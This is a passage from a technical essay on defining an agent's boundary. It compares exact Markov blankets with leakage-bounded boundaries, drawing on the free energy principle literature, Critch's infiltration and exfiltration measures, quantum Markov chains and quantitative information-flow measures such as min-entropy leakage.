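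Because the conjecture is about nonlinear systems, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two such systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. The first is a pair of Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. One variable from each system links the pair, and these two variables form the boundary. The researchers followed ten million trajectories from random starting points and sorted the results into a grid, dividing each of the six variables into 25 intervals. The conditional mutual information was clearly above zero for the linked systems and almost zero for the same systems without the link. The comparison matters because sparse data can make unrelated variables look related, and the grid has about 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories.

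Friston and colleagues had used the same pair of systems to illustrate their conjecture, and they found a blanket in a Gaussian approximation of the pair. They explicitly do not claim that the pair itself has one. A Gaussian distribution can represent only linear relationships between variables, so the approximation may have lost the dependence found using the grid.

The second example is an Ising model, which represents a magnet as a set of spins that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. This model has six spins, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. Again, there is no direct link between inside and outside. If the influences are symmetric, the system reaches thermal equilibrium. Its energy is the sum of two parts, one depending on the inside and the boundary, the other on the boundary and the outside. Because probability depends exponentially on energy, this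 sum becomes a product of two factors, and the blanket is exact.

With asymmetric influences, the system never reaches equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues tried ten thousand random sets of couplings for each setting and found conditional mutual information above zero, with larger values the further the system was from equilibrium. This counts against the conjecture, since living things stay out of equilibrium for as long as they live. However, the systems tested had only six spins, and Aguilera and colleagues leave open whether blankets become common in larger ones.

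Even if the conjecture were true, it would not answer the objection from physics, because it concerns the blanket at a single moment. In the example with the hand, the dynamic blanket is exact for any value of c because the modeller wrote no direct link between inside and outside into the equations. The next state of the inside depends only on its present state, the hand and fresh noise. Gravity links an agent's inside to its outside in both directions, and these models leave it out.

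Friston and colleagues still expect a blanket when the outside influences the inside directly, as long as the inside does not influence the outside in return. This one-way link could be the wire that carried one bit per second past the senses while the static blanket stayed perfect.

### Weak blankets

Friston, Da Costa and Parr, who helped develop the theory, concede part of the criticism in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021). They agree with Martin Biehl and his co-authors that missing links and a blanket do not in general imply each other, and they restrict the theory to systems that have both.

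In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), Heins and Da Costa then derived the exact condition under which a missing link produces a blanket in systems with Gaussian steady states, whether their equations are linear or nonlinear. An inside variable and an outside variable with no direct link are independent given the rest exactly when a certain sum over the other variables is zero. Each term in the sum multiplies a number describing how the system circulates between the inside variable and a third variable by the precision-matrix entry for that third variable and the outside variable. The condition does not establish how often missing links produce blankets, and Heins and Da Costa left it to future work to check whether realistic models meet it.

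In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022), Dalton Sakthivadivel, a mathematician at Stony Brook University, tried to show that large systems nearly always come close to having a strict Markov blanket. The paper calls the sum the *blanket index*, which must be exactly zero for a strict blanket but only small for a *weak Markov blanket*.

He has a physical reason for relaxing the definition. Real systems constantly exchange matter and energy with their surroundings, but fast exchanges tend to average out and have little effect on the slower variables that the system's survival depends on. On his account, only the variables we want to measure need a blanket, and only on the relevant timescale.

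His main theorem assumes that the products in the sum average out to zero, are largely independent of one another, and never exceed some size h. With n variables, the index for one pair can then be at most h(n − 1). Sakthivadivel divides the index by this maximum and proves that the chance of the result being further than ε from zero is below

2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

For a million variables and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 × 10⁻²².

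Much of the result comes from dividing the sum by its maximum. Suppose each product is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With a million products, the sum is typically about 1,000 away from zero, a thousandth of its maximum. With 100 million, the typical fraction falls to a ten-thousandth, but the sum itself grows to about 10,000, and a strict blanket depends on the sum. Under these assumptions, a larger system gets closer to having a blanket only relative to the worst possible case, and in absolute terms it gets further away unless the individual products shrink as the system grows. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that he has proved only a relative result, though he thinks it is enough.

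The assumptions are also open to doubt. Both numbers in each product come from the same dynamics, so they may not behave like unrelated random draws.

Small leaks between pairs of variables can also add up to a large leak between inside and outside. Suppose there are 1,000 Gaussian variables inside and 1,000 outside, and each inside variable has a correlation of 0.001 with each outside variable when everything else is held fixed. If the signs of these correlations are random and the variables are otherwise unrelated, each pair shares less than a millionth of a bit of information. But with a million pairs, the inside as a whole shares about 0.7 bits with the outside, given the boundary.

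Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) are much more confident in *On Bayesian Mechanics*. They write that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, because the probability of finding one approaches 1 as systems grow, and they note that even a teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules. They regard the linear counterexamples as edge cases with too few variables to matter. In the same passage, though, they describe the conjecture as proven "in an approximate form" and recommend the blanket index for measuring how far a system departs from the strict condition. The theorem supports at most these more cautious statements.

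I think it is fair to ask whether a weak blanket already concedes the case for bounds, and it mostly does.

If a boundary counts as long as some measure of unpermitted dependence is small, it is a leakage-bounded boundary, but nobody has yet stated how small the measure must be. Sakthivadivel cites the Ising results as evidence that weak blankets exist, while Aguilera and colleagues count the same positive values as failures. Without a stated limit, we can't tell from these values which of them is right.

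### A boundary as thick as light can cross

The speed of light can still give an exact boundary. Adam Elga remarks that nothing now happening on the Sun can affect a rock on Earth in the next ten seconds. The same reasoning applies at much smaller distances if the time is correspondingly shorter.

A region has an exact dynamic blanket if a closed shell of two layers surrounds its inside and each layer is so thick that light needs at least one time step to cross it. The outer layer counts as the agent's senses and the inner layer as its actions. During one step, influences from the outside can enter the outer layer but can't get past it. The next state of the inside and the inner layer therefore depends only on the present state of the inside and the shell, so the inward flow is exactly zero. Influences from the inside can't get past the inner layer during that step, so the outward flow is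 also zero.

The argument holds only if the shell has no gaps and its state includes every field within it, along with how fast each field is changing. A description that lists only the shell's atoms would miss the gravity and radio waves passing through. The time step must also be very short, at most 33 trillionths of a second for layers one centimetre thick. A step of one millisecond, about the length of a nerve impulse, would need layers 300 kilometres thick.

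An exact boundary also requires chance events to be local, and quantum entanglement can violate this condition. If one of two entangled particles is inside the boundary and the other is outside, someone who has seen the result of measuring the outer particle may be able to predict the result of measuring the inner one. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing inside or on the boundary determines that result beforehand. The outside therefore gives information about the next state of the inside that the present state of the inside and boundary does not, even though no signal crosses the boundary.

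Where the conditions hold, exact boundaries are trivial, because the argument doesn't depend on there being an agent. A cubic metre of seawater has an exact boundary just as a fish does. The causal blankets of Rosas and colleagues have the same drawback, since they exist for every division of a system into two processes. Aguilera and colleagues report that Heins and Da Costa make a related argument that blankets may appear where interactions are local in space, but that argument concerns a steady state at a single moment.

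The thick shell is an exact boundary because anything that crosses it counts as sensing or acting. A detector that reads an agent's bit through the wall has to pick up some field, and that field crosses the shell, so it counts as a permitted route instead of a leak. Leaks reappear with a thinner boundary, such as a person's sensory receptors and muscles or a computer's keyboard and screen, because gravity and heat bypass it. How much an agent leaks therefore depends on the boundary we choose for it, and the boundaries that interest us are mostly thin.

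### What licenses an idealisation

Someone who accepts all this can still defend the exact definitions as idealisations. Mechanics uses frictionless planes and perfectly rigid bodies, though neither exists, because they simplify the mathematics and show which features of a situation matter. A sealed boundary might do the same for agents. Boundaries might also be exact between the coarse variables that matter for agency, such as where a person's hand is or what a program has stored in memory, regardless of how the molecules interact.

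This defence leaves open whether blankets exist in the world or only in our models of it. *Markov blankets as boundary conditions* (2022) criticises Bruineberg and colleagues for leaning towards the second view and argues that blankets can be the actual boundaries of systems. On this account, whether they are depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment.

Coarser descriptions don't always make boundaries more exact, though. Suppose the outside has four equally likely states, a sensor copies the state, and the inside copies the sensor. The sensor is then an exact blanket. If we record only whether the sensor's reading is in the lower or upper half, the inside and outside still share 1 bit that this record leaves out. The coarse sensor is therefore no longer an exact blanket, even though nothing physical has changed. An exact boundary between coarse variables needs a description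 that drops the right details from all three parts.

We can calculate when the frictionless plane is a good idealisation. On a slope of 30 degrees, a block with a friction coefficient of 0.01 accelerates 1.7% more slowly than the frictionless formula predicts. With a coefficient of 0.3, which is realistic for wood on wood, it accelerates 52% more slowly. Engineers use the idealisation when they know the error is small enough for their purpose.

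A digital circuit that removes small disturbances at every step passes the same kind of test. We can treat it as sealed against them because we can estimate the leak and see that it is negligible. Knowing that the physical influence is weak wouldn't be enough, since in Elga's classical example even the tiny pull of the Moon rock ends up changing the amplifier's sounds.

A defender might object that some idealisations are useful without being nearly true. In the standard theory of phase transitions, only an infinitely large system has a perfectly sharp boiling point, and a cup of water isn't nearly infinite. Physicists still use the infinite system because it explains why boiling is so abrupt. But they can also show that the transition gets sharper as the number of molecules grows, and that in a cup of water the remaining blur is far too small to notice. The infinite system therefore closely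 matches the cup in the behaviour that matters, despite the difference in size.

Sakthivadivel similarly treats strict blankets as something that systems approach as they grow. The comparison requires the leakage itself to shrink with size, but his theorem shows only that the index shrinks as a fraction of its maximum.

An idealised boundary also has to support conclusions that remain roughly true when the boundary leaks. Some do. One is that the inside can't carry more information about the outside than about the boundary. If the boundary leaks at most ε bits, meaning that I(inside; outside | boundary) is no larger than ε, this becomes

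I(inside; outside) ≤ I(inside; boundary) + ε.

If the inside carries 10 bits about the boundary and the leak is 0.0072 bits, the inside carries at most 10.0072 bits about the outside. Assuming an exact blanket would put that limit at 10 bits, which is off by less than a hundredth of a bit. The idealisation is safe here because ε limits the leakage.

Other conclusions do not depend on an exact blanket. Aguilera and colleagues show that in linear systems the most likely inside state can track the most likely outside state with or without a blanket, although proponents of the free energy principle often say that the blanket is what allows this tracking.

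Noninterference works less well as an idealisation, because a single exception, however rare, makes its guarantee false. A limit on average leakage can't restore that guarantee. Someone who needs protection against every possible input, even unlikely ones, has to find a weaker guarantee that still covers all of them or show that the exceptions can't occur.

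## A boundary defined by an upper limit on leakage

An idealised boundary supports safe conclusions when someone knows how much can get past it. The alternative definition of separateness makes that limit part of what a boundary is. Take a partition into inside, boundary and outside, and choose a number of bits, ε. The partition is a *boundary at level ε* if, at every time step,

I(next inside and actions; outside | inside, boundary) ≤ ε

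I(next outside and senses; inside | outside, boundary) ≤ ε

The first line limits what gets in without passing through the senses. Given the agent's complete present state, knowing the outside as well can add at most ε bits of information about the agent's next step. The second line applies the same condition to what gets out. If ε is 0, the definition reduces to the dynamic Markov blanket.

The agent still has a boundary at level 0.01 with the detector that is right 55% of the time, which picks up 0.0072 bits, but not with the one that is right 99% of the time.

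Every partition counts as a boundary if the leakage limit is high enough. If the inside and the actions together have only 256 possible states, neither flow can exceed 8 bits, so any such partition is a boundary at level 8, however badly it leaks. This definition makes separateness a matter of degree, so calling something a leakage-bounded boundary is informative only if we state the limit.

The definition also needs variables with some noise or a finite precision. Suppose an outside object nudges a variable inside the agent, and both the nudge and the noise in that variable follow bell curves. If the nudge is typically a hundredth the size of the noise, it carries about 0.00007 bits. With less noise the same nudge carries more, and with no noise it carries infinitely many bits, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. In classical mechanics, someone who knew everything else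 exactly could work out the position of Elga's Moon rock to any precision from a single air molecule, so no finite ε would bound the leakage.

### Approximate noninterference

Di Pierro and colleagues relaxed noninterference in a similar way. They argue that real systems can hardly ever achieve absolute noninterference, and that people often don't intend their systems to be completely secure.

The test involves two programs that differ only in a secret, and a spy who tries to find out which one is running. Under the strict definition, every result must have the same probability with either program. Under the relaxed definition, the probability of any single result may differ by up to ε between the programs, even for the most successful spy in a stated set. In the parity program, the output 0 has probability 3/4 if the secret number is even and 1/4 if it is odd, so the difference is 1/2. For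 the 55% detector, the difference is 0.1.

An upper limit on leakage is useful because it can distinguish between designs that both violate plain noninterference. Suppose two cash machines each accept a different PIN out of 10,000 and sound an alarm for any other, and a spy tries a PIN at random. The probability that the spy enters the first machine's PIN and gets cash is 1/10,000 if that machine is running and 0 if the other is, so ε is 1/10,000. If the machines displayed their PINs, ε would be 1.

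The value of ε depends on which spies we allow. In another example from Di Pierro and colleagues, one program posts two messages on a shared board, one at a time and in random order, and a second program posts both at once. The board ends up the same either way, but a spy program that reads it at an unpredictable moment may see only one of the first program's messages. One such spy responds differently to the two messages, and one of its responses has probability 7/12 with the first program and 2/3 with the second. ε is therefore 1/12 for this spy, but it is 0 for a spy that waits for some other message and posts one fixed response.

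An attacker who can act on a system is more dangerous than one who only watches. For example, a program that does nothing until it receives a certain message looks the same as a program that never does anything, but an attacker can reveal the difference by posting that message. Di Pierro and colleagues conclude that no system is secure against an omnipotent attacker, so a claim about ε has to come with a description of the attackers.

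They also connect ε to the number of tests a spy needs. The spy runs the unknown program n times, counts how often the most telling result comes up, and picks the program whose expected frequency is closer. If that result has probability p with the program that is really running, the chance of a correct guess is roughly the area under the standard bell curve to the left of

z = ε√n / (2√(p(1 − p))).

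Di Pierro and colleagues work this out for the message board. The other two rows apply the same formula.

| What the spy must tell apart | ε | Correct after 9 runs | Correct after 144 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd secret, parity program | 0.5 | 96% | nearly 100% | 9 |
| Agent's bit, 55% detector | 0.1 | 62% | 89% | about 270 |
| The two message-board programs | 0.083 | 60% | 84% | about 380 |

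With ε at 0, the spy is right half the time however long the test goes on. Otherwise, halving ε means the spy needs about four times as many runs. For probabilities near one half, mutual information shrinks with the square of ε, so halving the leakage in bits roughly doubles the number of runs needed. A limit on leakage therefore limits how fast a patient observer can learn a secret that stays the same from run to run.

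A weakness of this version is that ε depends only on the result whose probability differs most. Suppose one program prints a random even number below 20,000 and another prints a random odd one. Each number has probability 1/10,000 under one program and 0 under the other, so ε is 1/10,000, the same as for the cash machines. But you can tell which program is running from a single number it prints. Adding up the differences over all results would avoid this problem.

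Aldini, Bravetti and colleagues, in *Two Formal Approaches for Approximating Noninterference Properties*, describe the aim as a system that is secure "enough". A designer can't rule out a thief guessing a PIN, but can make a correct guess as unlikely as desired by requiring longer PINs and allowing fewer attempts. They also discuss a faulty program that publishes a customer's PIN with a small probability p and otherwise a random number from 0 to 9999. They argue that if p is very close to 0, the program is an acceptable approximation of one that always publishes a random number, because an observer would have a negligible chance of telling the two programs apart even after many runs.

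How close p must be to 0 depends on how many runs the observer gets. If p is 0.001, then in 10,000 runs the true PIN comes up about 11 times on average and each other number about once. In 100 runs, the true PIN most likely doesn't come up at all.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

The closest thing to the definition at the start of this section is Andrew Critch's. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he calls the boundary of a living system an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because some information may bypass it, and directed because it has separate parts for inward and outward influence. Write V for the viscera, A for the active part of the boundary, P for the passive part and E for the environment. His two measures are

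Infil = Agg over t of I( (V, A) at t+1 ; E at t | V, A, P at t )

Exfil = Agg over t of I( (P, E) at t+1 ; V at t | A, P, E at t )

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the values from different times, such as the average or the maximum. With the maximum, a partition is a boundary at level ε exactly when infiltration and exfiltration are both at most ε. Critch does not set a numerical limit.

The 55% detector causes exfiltration because the agent's bit is part of the viscera and the reading, one step later, is part of the environment. Exfiltration is 0.0072 bits for the first reading, and infiltration is 0 because no information flows back to the agent.

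Both measures depend on which parts of the boundary count as active, and normal events can count as leaks whichever way a part is classified. For example, if a person's hand is active, the wind's push on it counts as infiltration, because the environment has changed an action directly. If the hand is passive, the wind is an ordinary sensation, but the person causes exfiltration by moving the hand.

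Scott Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames are a related theory of agents, objected in a comment on Critch's post to splitting the boundary into separate active and passive parts. He agrees that a boundary only partly screens off the inside, but thinks that some parts of it will seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. He would define the active part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing in from the environment. These parts could overlap, as he thinks they should for the hand. Critch suggested keeping them separate by using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors, to work out how much each side controls each feature. This would assign the hand to one part, but the other side's influence on it would still count as leakage.

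### Predicting an agent without looking outside

Critch wants these measures for a larger definition, in which a living system's viscera and boundary together make decisions that keep the system going. A *decision rule*, in his sense, gives probabilities for the next viscera and actions based on the present viscera, actions and perceptions, but not the environment. He expects every such rule to be somewhat wrong because the environment also influences the viscera directly.

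One of the ways he suggests to measure the error is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If events have probabilities p(x) but someone predicts them with probabilities q(x), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)),

which is the average number of bits of extra surprise that the wrong probabilities cause. It is 0 only if p and q are the same.

Critch points out that if a decision rule describes the system perfectly, infiltration must be zero, and that if a rule fits well, infiltration can't be very large. With this measure of error, the relation is exact at each time step:

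error of the rule = infiltration + error about the agent's typical behaviour.

The last term compares the rule with the best possible prediction from the viscera and boundary alone. This term is zero for the best rule, so infiltration equals that rule's error. This follows from a standard identity, which equates the average error from ignoring a variable with the conditional mutual information. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the identity in one of its proofs.

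Suppose an animal is about to turn left or right, and its internal state and senses make both equally likely. It can't sense magnetic fields, but a magnetic field affects its nerves directly. It turns left 55% of the time when the field points north and 45% of the time when it points south, and the field points each way equally often. The best rule that ignores the field gives left a 50% probability. It loses 0.0072 bits per turn compared with the best rule that uses the field, and this loss equals the infiltration. A rule that gives left a 60% probability loses a further 0.029 bits per turn because the animal turns left only 50% of the time overall.

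A low limit on infiltration therefore guarantees that some decision rule predicts the agent almost as well as someone who could see the entire world. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the rule or write it down. Critch considers a limited family of rules, such as those a neural network of a certain size can represent, and that family might not contain one that predicts well. He also stresses that a good fit doesn't mean the agent makes good decisions, since an animal that always walks in circles is also very easy to predict.

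Similarly, Critch's *situation rule* predicts the environment and the agent's perceptions without information about the viscera, and it can be exact only if exfiltration is zero.

To count as alive in Critch's sense, the system must also continue to fit its decision rule. A bacterium that swims into bleach may follow its rule perfectly until the bleach dissolves its membrane, after which the rule no longer describes anything. A system survives if its own decisions and its surroundings don't make the rule badly wrong.

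*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Chris Lakin's simplified account of Critch's proposal, gives more weight to what agents do about their leaks. Airborne viruses can affect a person in ways the person can't control, and brain activity produces faint fields outside the head. But Lakin says that humans are "actively minimizing that leakage". For example, people who don't want others to predict them take evasive action, and Lakin would improve his immunity to viruses if he could do so cheaply.

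This helps to distinguish a fish from a cubic metre of seawater, which can also have an exact boundary. A fish's skin, gills and immune system keep many influences out, and the fish has to keep repairing them. They would soon stop working if it died. Nothing in the seawater keeps influences out in this way.

"Minimizing" is probably too strong, though. Lakin's own condition is that better immunity take little effort, and any animal would lose more than it gained by shutting out every influence. So we should expect an agent to leave some leaks open even if it could close them.

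### Facts that both sides know

Wentworth and Lorell ask when two observers who make the same predictions can translate each other's concepts, such as "temperature", even if their internal models differ. One of their conditions, which they call mediation, is a leakage bound. It requires two parts of the world to be independent given the concept, and its approximate version lets them share up to ε bits given the concept. If we replace the concept with an agent's boundary and the two parts with its inside and outside, the approximate condition is the single-moment version of a boundary at level ε.

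The other condition is redundancy. A fact is redundant if each of the two parts is enough to work it out, with at most ε_red bits of uncertainty remaining. Wentworth and Lorell prove that someone who knows only the mediating variable can then work out the fact with at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty, where ε_med is the leakage past that variable.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails is in the majority, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. They nearly always have the same majority. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about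 that majority. The true figure is smaller, and Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 is also a valid limit.

For agents, the simplest case is a fact that both sides record without error, so ε_red is 0. If the boundary leaks at most 0.01 bits, someone who sees only the boundary has at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the fact. For a yes-or-no fact, they can name the answer correctly at least 99.5% of the time. With a sealed boundary, they would always be right. The result does not cover old memories, which a single-moment condition counts as leaks.

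The theorem is less useful for systems with many separate parts, because its error limit grows with their number. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the first 500 and the last 500 into two blocks and treating each block as one large observation. An agent's inside and outside are already two such blocks.

### The nearest sealed system

A small leak also means that some imaginary system with a sealed boundary would behave almost exactly like the real one. Let P be the real probability distribution over inside, boundary and outside. As Sutter (2018), in *Approximate quantum Markov chains*, explains, the leakage equals the divergence between P and the closest distribution Q that has an exact blanket:

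I(inside; outside | boundary) = minimum of D(P‖Q) over all Q with an exact blanket.

*Robustness of quantum Markov chains* (Ibinson, Linden and Winter, 2006) proves this by splitting the divergence, for any such Q, into four parts. Three of them measure how far Q's probabilities are from the real system's for the boundary, for the inside given the boundary, and for the outside given the boundary. These parts are never negative, and all three are zero if the probabilities match. The fourth part is the conditional mutual information, which doesn't depend on Q.

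The proof also shows that the nearest sealed system has the same boundary as the real one, and each side has the same relation to that boundary, but there is no further link between the two sides. In the detector example, the agent's bit is still fair and the detector still reads 0 and 1 equally often, but the readings are independent of the bit.

The converse also holds. Wentworth and Lorell's general rule of factorization transfer, which they prove, implies that if some sealed model diverges from the real system by at most ε bits, then the real system leaks at most ε bits. Someone who idealises a boundary as sealed and knows that the divergence is small therefore knows that the leak is no larger.

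Most people don't think in bits of divergence, but a result called Pinsker's inequality converts them into ordinary probabilities. The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If the leakage is I bits, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation between the real system and the nearest sealed one to at most

√(I × ln 2 / 2).

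For the 55% detector, this limit is 0.05004, almost exactly the true distance of 0.05. The reading matches the agent's bit with probability 0.55 in the real system and 0.5 in the sealed one. No other statement about the bit and the reading differs in probability by more than 5 percentage points between the two systems.

| Leakage in bits | Largest possible error in any probability from assuming a sealed boundary |
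|---|---|
| 1 | 59 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 5.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.59 |
| 0.000001 | 0.059 |

Because the limit on the error scales with the square root of the leakage, cutting that limit to a tenth requires cutting the leakage to a hundredth. When the leakage is above about 2.9 bits, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and so excludes nothing.

An error of 0.59 percentage points would matter a great deal for a rare disaster. Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-million chance under the sealed model, and the boundary leaks 0.0001 bits. Pinsker's inequality then allows a real chance of up to about 5,900 in a million. Using the divergence directly gives a much better limit, because no event can contribute more than the total divergence, and a rare event that became thousands of times more likely would contribute far more than that. With these figures, the real chance is at most about 29 in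 a million.

These limits hold for the probabilities used in P. If P assigns a very low probability to an outside state, the boundary may leak badly in that state while the average leakage stays low. The choice of measure has to account for this.

The same calculation works for an agent moving through time, one step at a time. For a single step, the nearest fully sealed system is one in which the agent's next state depends only on the agent and the next state of the surroundings depends only on the surroundings and the boundary. The divergence from it is

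infiltration + exfiltration + I(agent's next state; surroundings' next state | everything now),

where the agent's state includes its actions and the surroundings include its senses. Critch's two measures leave out the third term. It is zero if separate chance events affect the two sides, which his causal diagram assumes. But if one chance event affected both sides at once, as measurements on a pair of entangled particles can, infiltration and exfiltration could both be zero while the two sides gained a bit in common at every step. Rosas and colleagues use a similar term to judge their causal blankets. A definition that is meant to keep an agent close to a sealed one should limit all three terms.

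### When probabilities are quantum

Leakage equals the distance to the nearest sealed state for ordinary probabilities, but not for quantum states. Ibinson and colleagues define a quantum version of the exact blanket and show that leakage, measured by quantum conditional mutual information, is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest state that has one. They construct states for which the distance is much greater than this limit, and the gap can grow with the size of the system. Sutter notes that a quantum state can be far from every sealed one however small its leakage is. A small leak in a quantum system therefore does not guarantee that a sealed system would behave in nearly the same way.

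A weaker guarantee still holds for quantum states with a small leak. In the ordinary case, someone who loses all record of the outside can use a sealed boundary alone to generate a new outside with all the right correlations. Fawzi and Renner showed in *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains* (2014) that a similar reconstruction is approximately possible for quantum states when the leak is small. The leakage is an upper limit on the distance between the real state and the best reconstruction. *Quantum Approximate Markov Chains are Thermal* (2016) accordingly interprets a small quantum leak to mean that the two sides are correlated only through the middle, up to a small error.

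For ordinary probabilities, a system is close to a sealed one exactly when its outside can be approximately reconstructed from its boundary, because generating the outside from the boundary alone always produces a sealed system. In quantum mechanics, generating the outside can disturb the boundary and its correlations with the inside, so the result may not be sealed. *Robustness of Fixed Points of Quantum Channels* (2024) describes the quantum theory as much more complicated than the classical one.

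The classical result is probably good enough for a bacterium, a person or an ordinary computer, because decoherence quickly destroys most quantum correlations in anything warm. But for a quantum computer, a leakage of at most ε implies only that the boundary is nearly enough to reconstruct the outside, not that the computer is nearly sealed.

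## Which measure of leakage to bound

A boundary at level ε limits mutual information, which is an average. If an agent reveals its complete state once in ten thousand steps and nothing otherwise, its average leakage can be as low as that of an agent that reveals a little at every step. Whether the two agents are equally separate depends on what the limit is supposed to protect.

Computer security researchers faced a similar question about secrets. Many measured leaks by mutual information until Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that this was a mistake and proposed a measure based on the chance of guessing the secret. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) credits his paper with making the measurement of leaks "an essential advance rather than merely an interesting possibility". Mutual information suits an engineer who sends messages through a channel many times, as Mestel (2019) explains in *Quantifying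 information flow in interactive systems*, but a spy may get only one look.

### Two leaks of about nine bits

Suppose an agent's internal state is a 64-bit number, with every value equally likely, and an outsider observes it once through a leak. An *all-or-nothing leak* reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. A *nine-digit leak* always reveals only the last nine binary digits. These are two of Smith's programs with specific numbers filled in. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, reproduces his general calculation.

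The all-or-nothing leak carries 8.17 bits of mutual information. The outsider learns all 64 bits one time in eight, which contributes 8 bits on average. The rest of the time, the outsider learns only that the number isn't divisible by 8, which contributes the other 0.17. The nine-digit leak carries exactly 9 bits, so it is slightly worse by this measure.

An outsider who wants to know the agent's state does far better with the all-or-nothing leak, which reveals the whole state one time in eight. The nine-digit leak leaves 55 digits unknown, so the best guess is right only about once in 36 quadrillion tries.

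A limit on mutual information does limit the chance of guessing the state, by Fano's inequality. If the state has n equally likely bits and I of them leak on average, the chance of guessing it in one try is at most about (I + 1)/n. This bound is 14% for the all-or-nothing leak, close to the true 12.5%, but 16% for the nine-digit leak, which is trillions of times too high. Smith argued that nobody can tighten the inequality much, because a leak of about nine bits might be either of these.

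### The chance of a correct guess

Smith's measure starts from the chance of guessing the hidden state X in one try. Before seeing anything, the best guess is the most probable value, so the chance of being right is

V(X) = the largest p(x).

After an observation y, the best guess is whichever value is now the most probable. Averaging over all the observations gives

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) × (the largest p(x|y)).

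*Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the factor by which the observation raises this chance:

log₂ ( V(X|Y) / V(X) ).

Min-entropy leakage is named after *min-entropy*, which is log₂(1/V(X)). Smith measures the uncertainty remaining after the observation as log₂(1/V(X|Y)), and the leakage is the min-entropy minus this remaining uncertainty. He averages the chances of a correct guess before taking the logarithm, whereas mutual information is calculated from the average remaining entropy.

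The password check with four equally likely passwords shows how the two differ. The chance of guessing the password starts at 1/4. A guess is certain to be right after "match" and right one time in three after "no match", so the overall chance doubles to 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, a leak of 1 bit. Yasuoka and Terauchi also calculate the average number of guesses an attacker needs, which falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

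| | Password check | Program that prints the password |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Average number of guesses saved | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Smith proved that when every state is equally likely and the program doesn't use chance, the min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The password check has two outputs, so it again leaks 1 bit. The nine-digit leak has 2⁹ outputs and leaks 9 bits, as before. But the all-or-nothing leak has 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs and leaks 61 bits, compared with 8.17 by mutual information.

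The 55% detector raises the chance of guessing the agent's bit from 0.5 to 0.55, a factor of 1.1, so its min-entropy leakage is about 0.14 bits. This is 19 times its mutual information of 0.0072 bits. The ratio grows as the detector gets worse, because halving its advantage over a coin toss halves the min-entropy leakage but cuts the mutual information to a quarter. A detector that is right 50.0001% of the time has a min-entropy leakage of about three millionths of a bit and mutual information of about three trillionths of a bit.

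The same ε can therefore be much stricter under one measure than under another. With ε at 0.01 bits, a limit on mutual information allows a detector to be right up to 55.9% of the time, while a limit on min-entropy leakage allows only 50.35%.

### When the best guess stays the same

Min-entropy leakage isn't always the larger of the two. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of an imperfect cancer test in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*.

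| Patient | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No cancer | 0.07 | 0.93 |

One patient in 125 has cancer. A positive test result raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to 9.4%, but the best guess is still "no cancer". Because the test never changes the best guess, its min-entropy leakage is exactly 0, but its mutual information is about 0.023 bits.

Min-entropy leakage has a serious flaw as a measure of separateness, because it can be 0 even when a detector gives an outsider real warning. An agent might spend nearly all its time at rest, and the detector might usually pick up the rare moments when it is about to act. If the best guess after any reading is still "at rest", the min-entropy leakage is 0. Yasuoka and Terauchi's result that zero leakage means noninterference by either measure applies only to programs that don't use chance, and almost any physical leak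 is noisy.

Even when a system reveals a secret completely, its min-entropy leakage can be lower than its mutual information. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (Kawamoto and Given-Wilson, 2015) describes a system that fully reveals a two-bit secret whose four possible values have probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. The system leaks 1.93 bits measured by mutual information but only 1.51 bits measured by min-entropy, because a spy could guess the secret correctly 35% of the time before observing the system.

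### What the observer wants

Alvim (2018) notes that the one-guess measure assumes the adversary has to guess the secret exactly, in one try. Many observers don't need all of the secret, or don't need it exactly. A hunter needs to know roughly where an animal will be, and a business rival may care about only one of a firm's plans.

A *gain function* describes what an observer wants. It gives a number g(w, x) between 0 and 1 for how much the observer gains from making guess w when the state is x. The guesses don't have to be states. They can be regions, properties or lists of three candidates. The best expected gain before and after an observation is

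before = the largest, over all guesses w, of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

after = Σ p(y) × (the largest, over all guesses w, of Σ p(x|y) g(w, x)),

and *g-leakage* is log₂(after/before). If the observer gains 1 for naming the exact state and 0 for anything else, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage.

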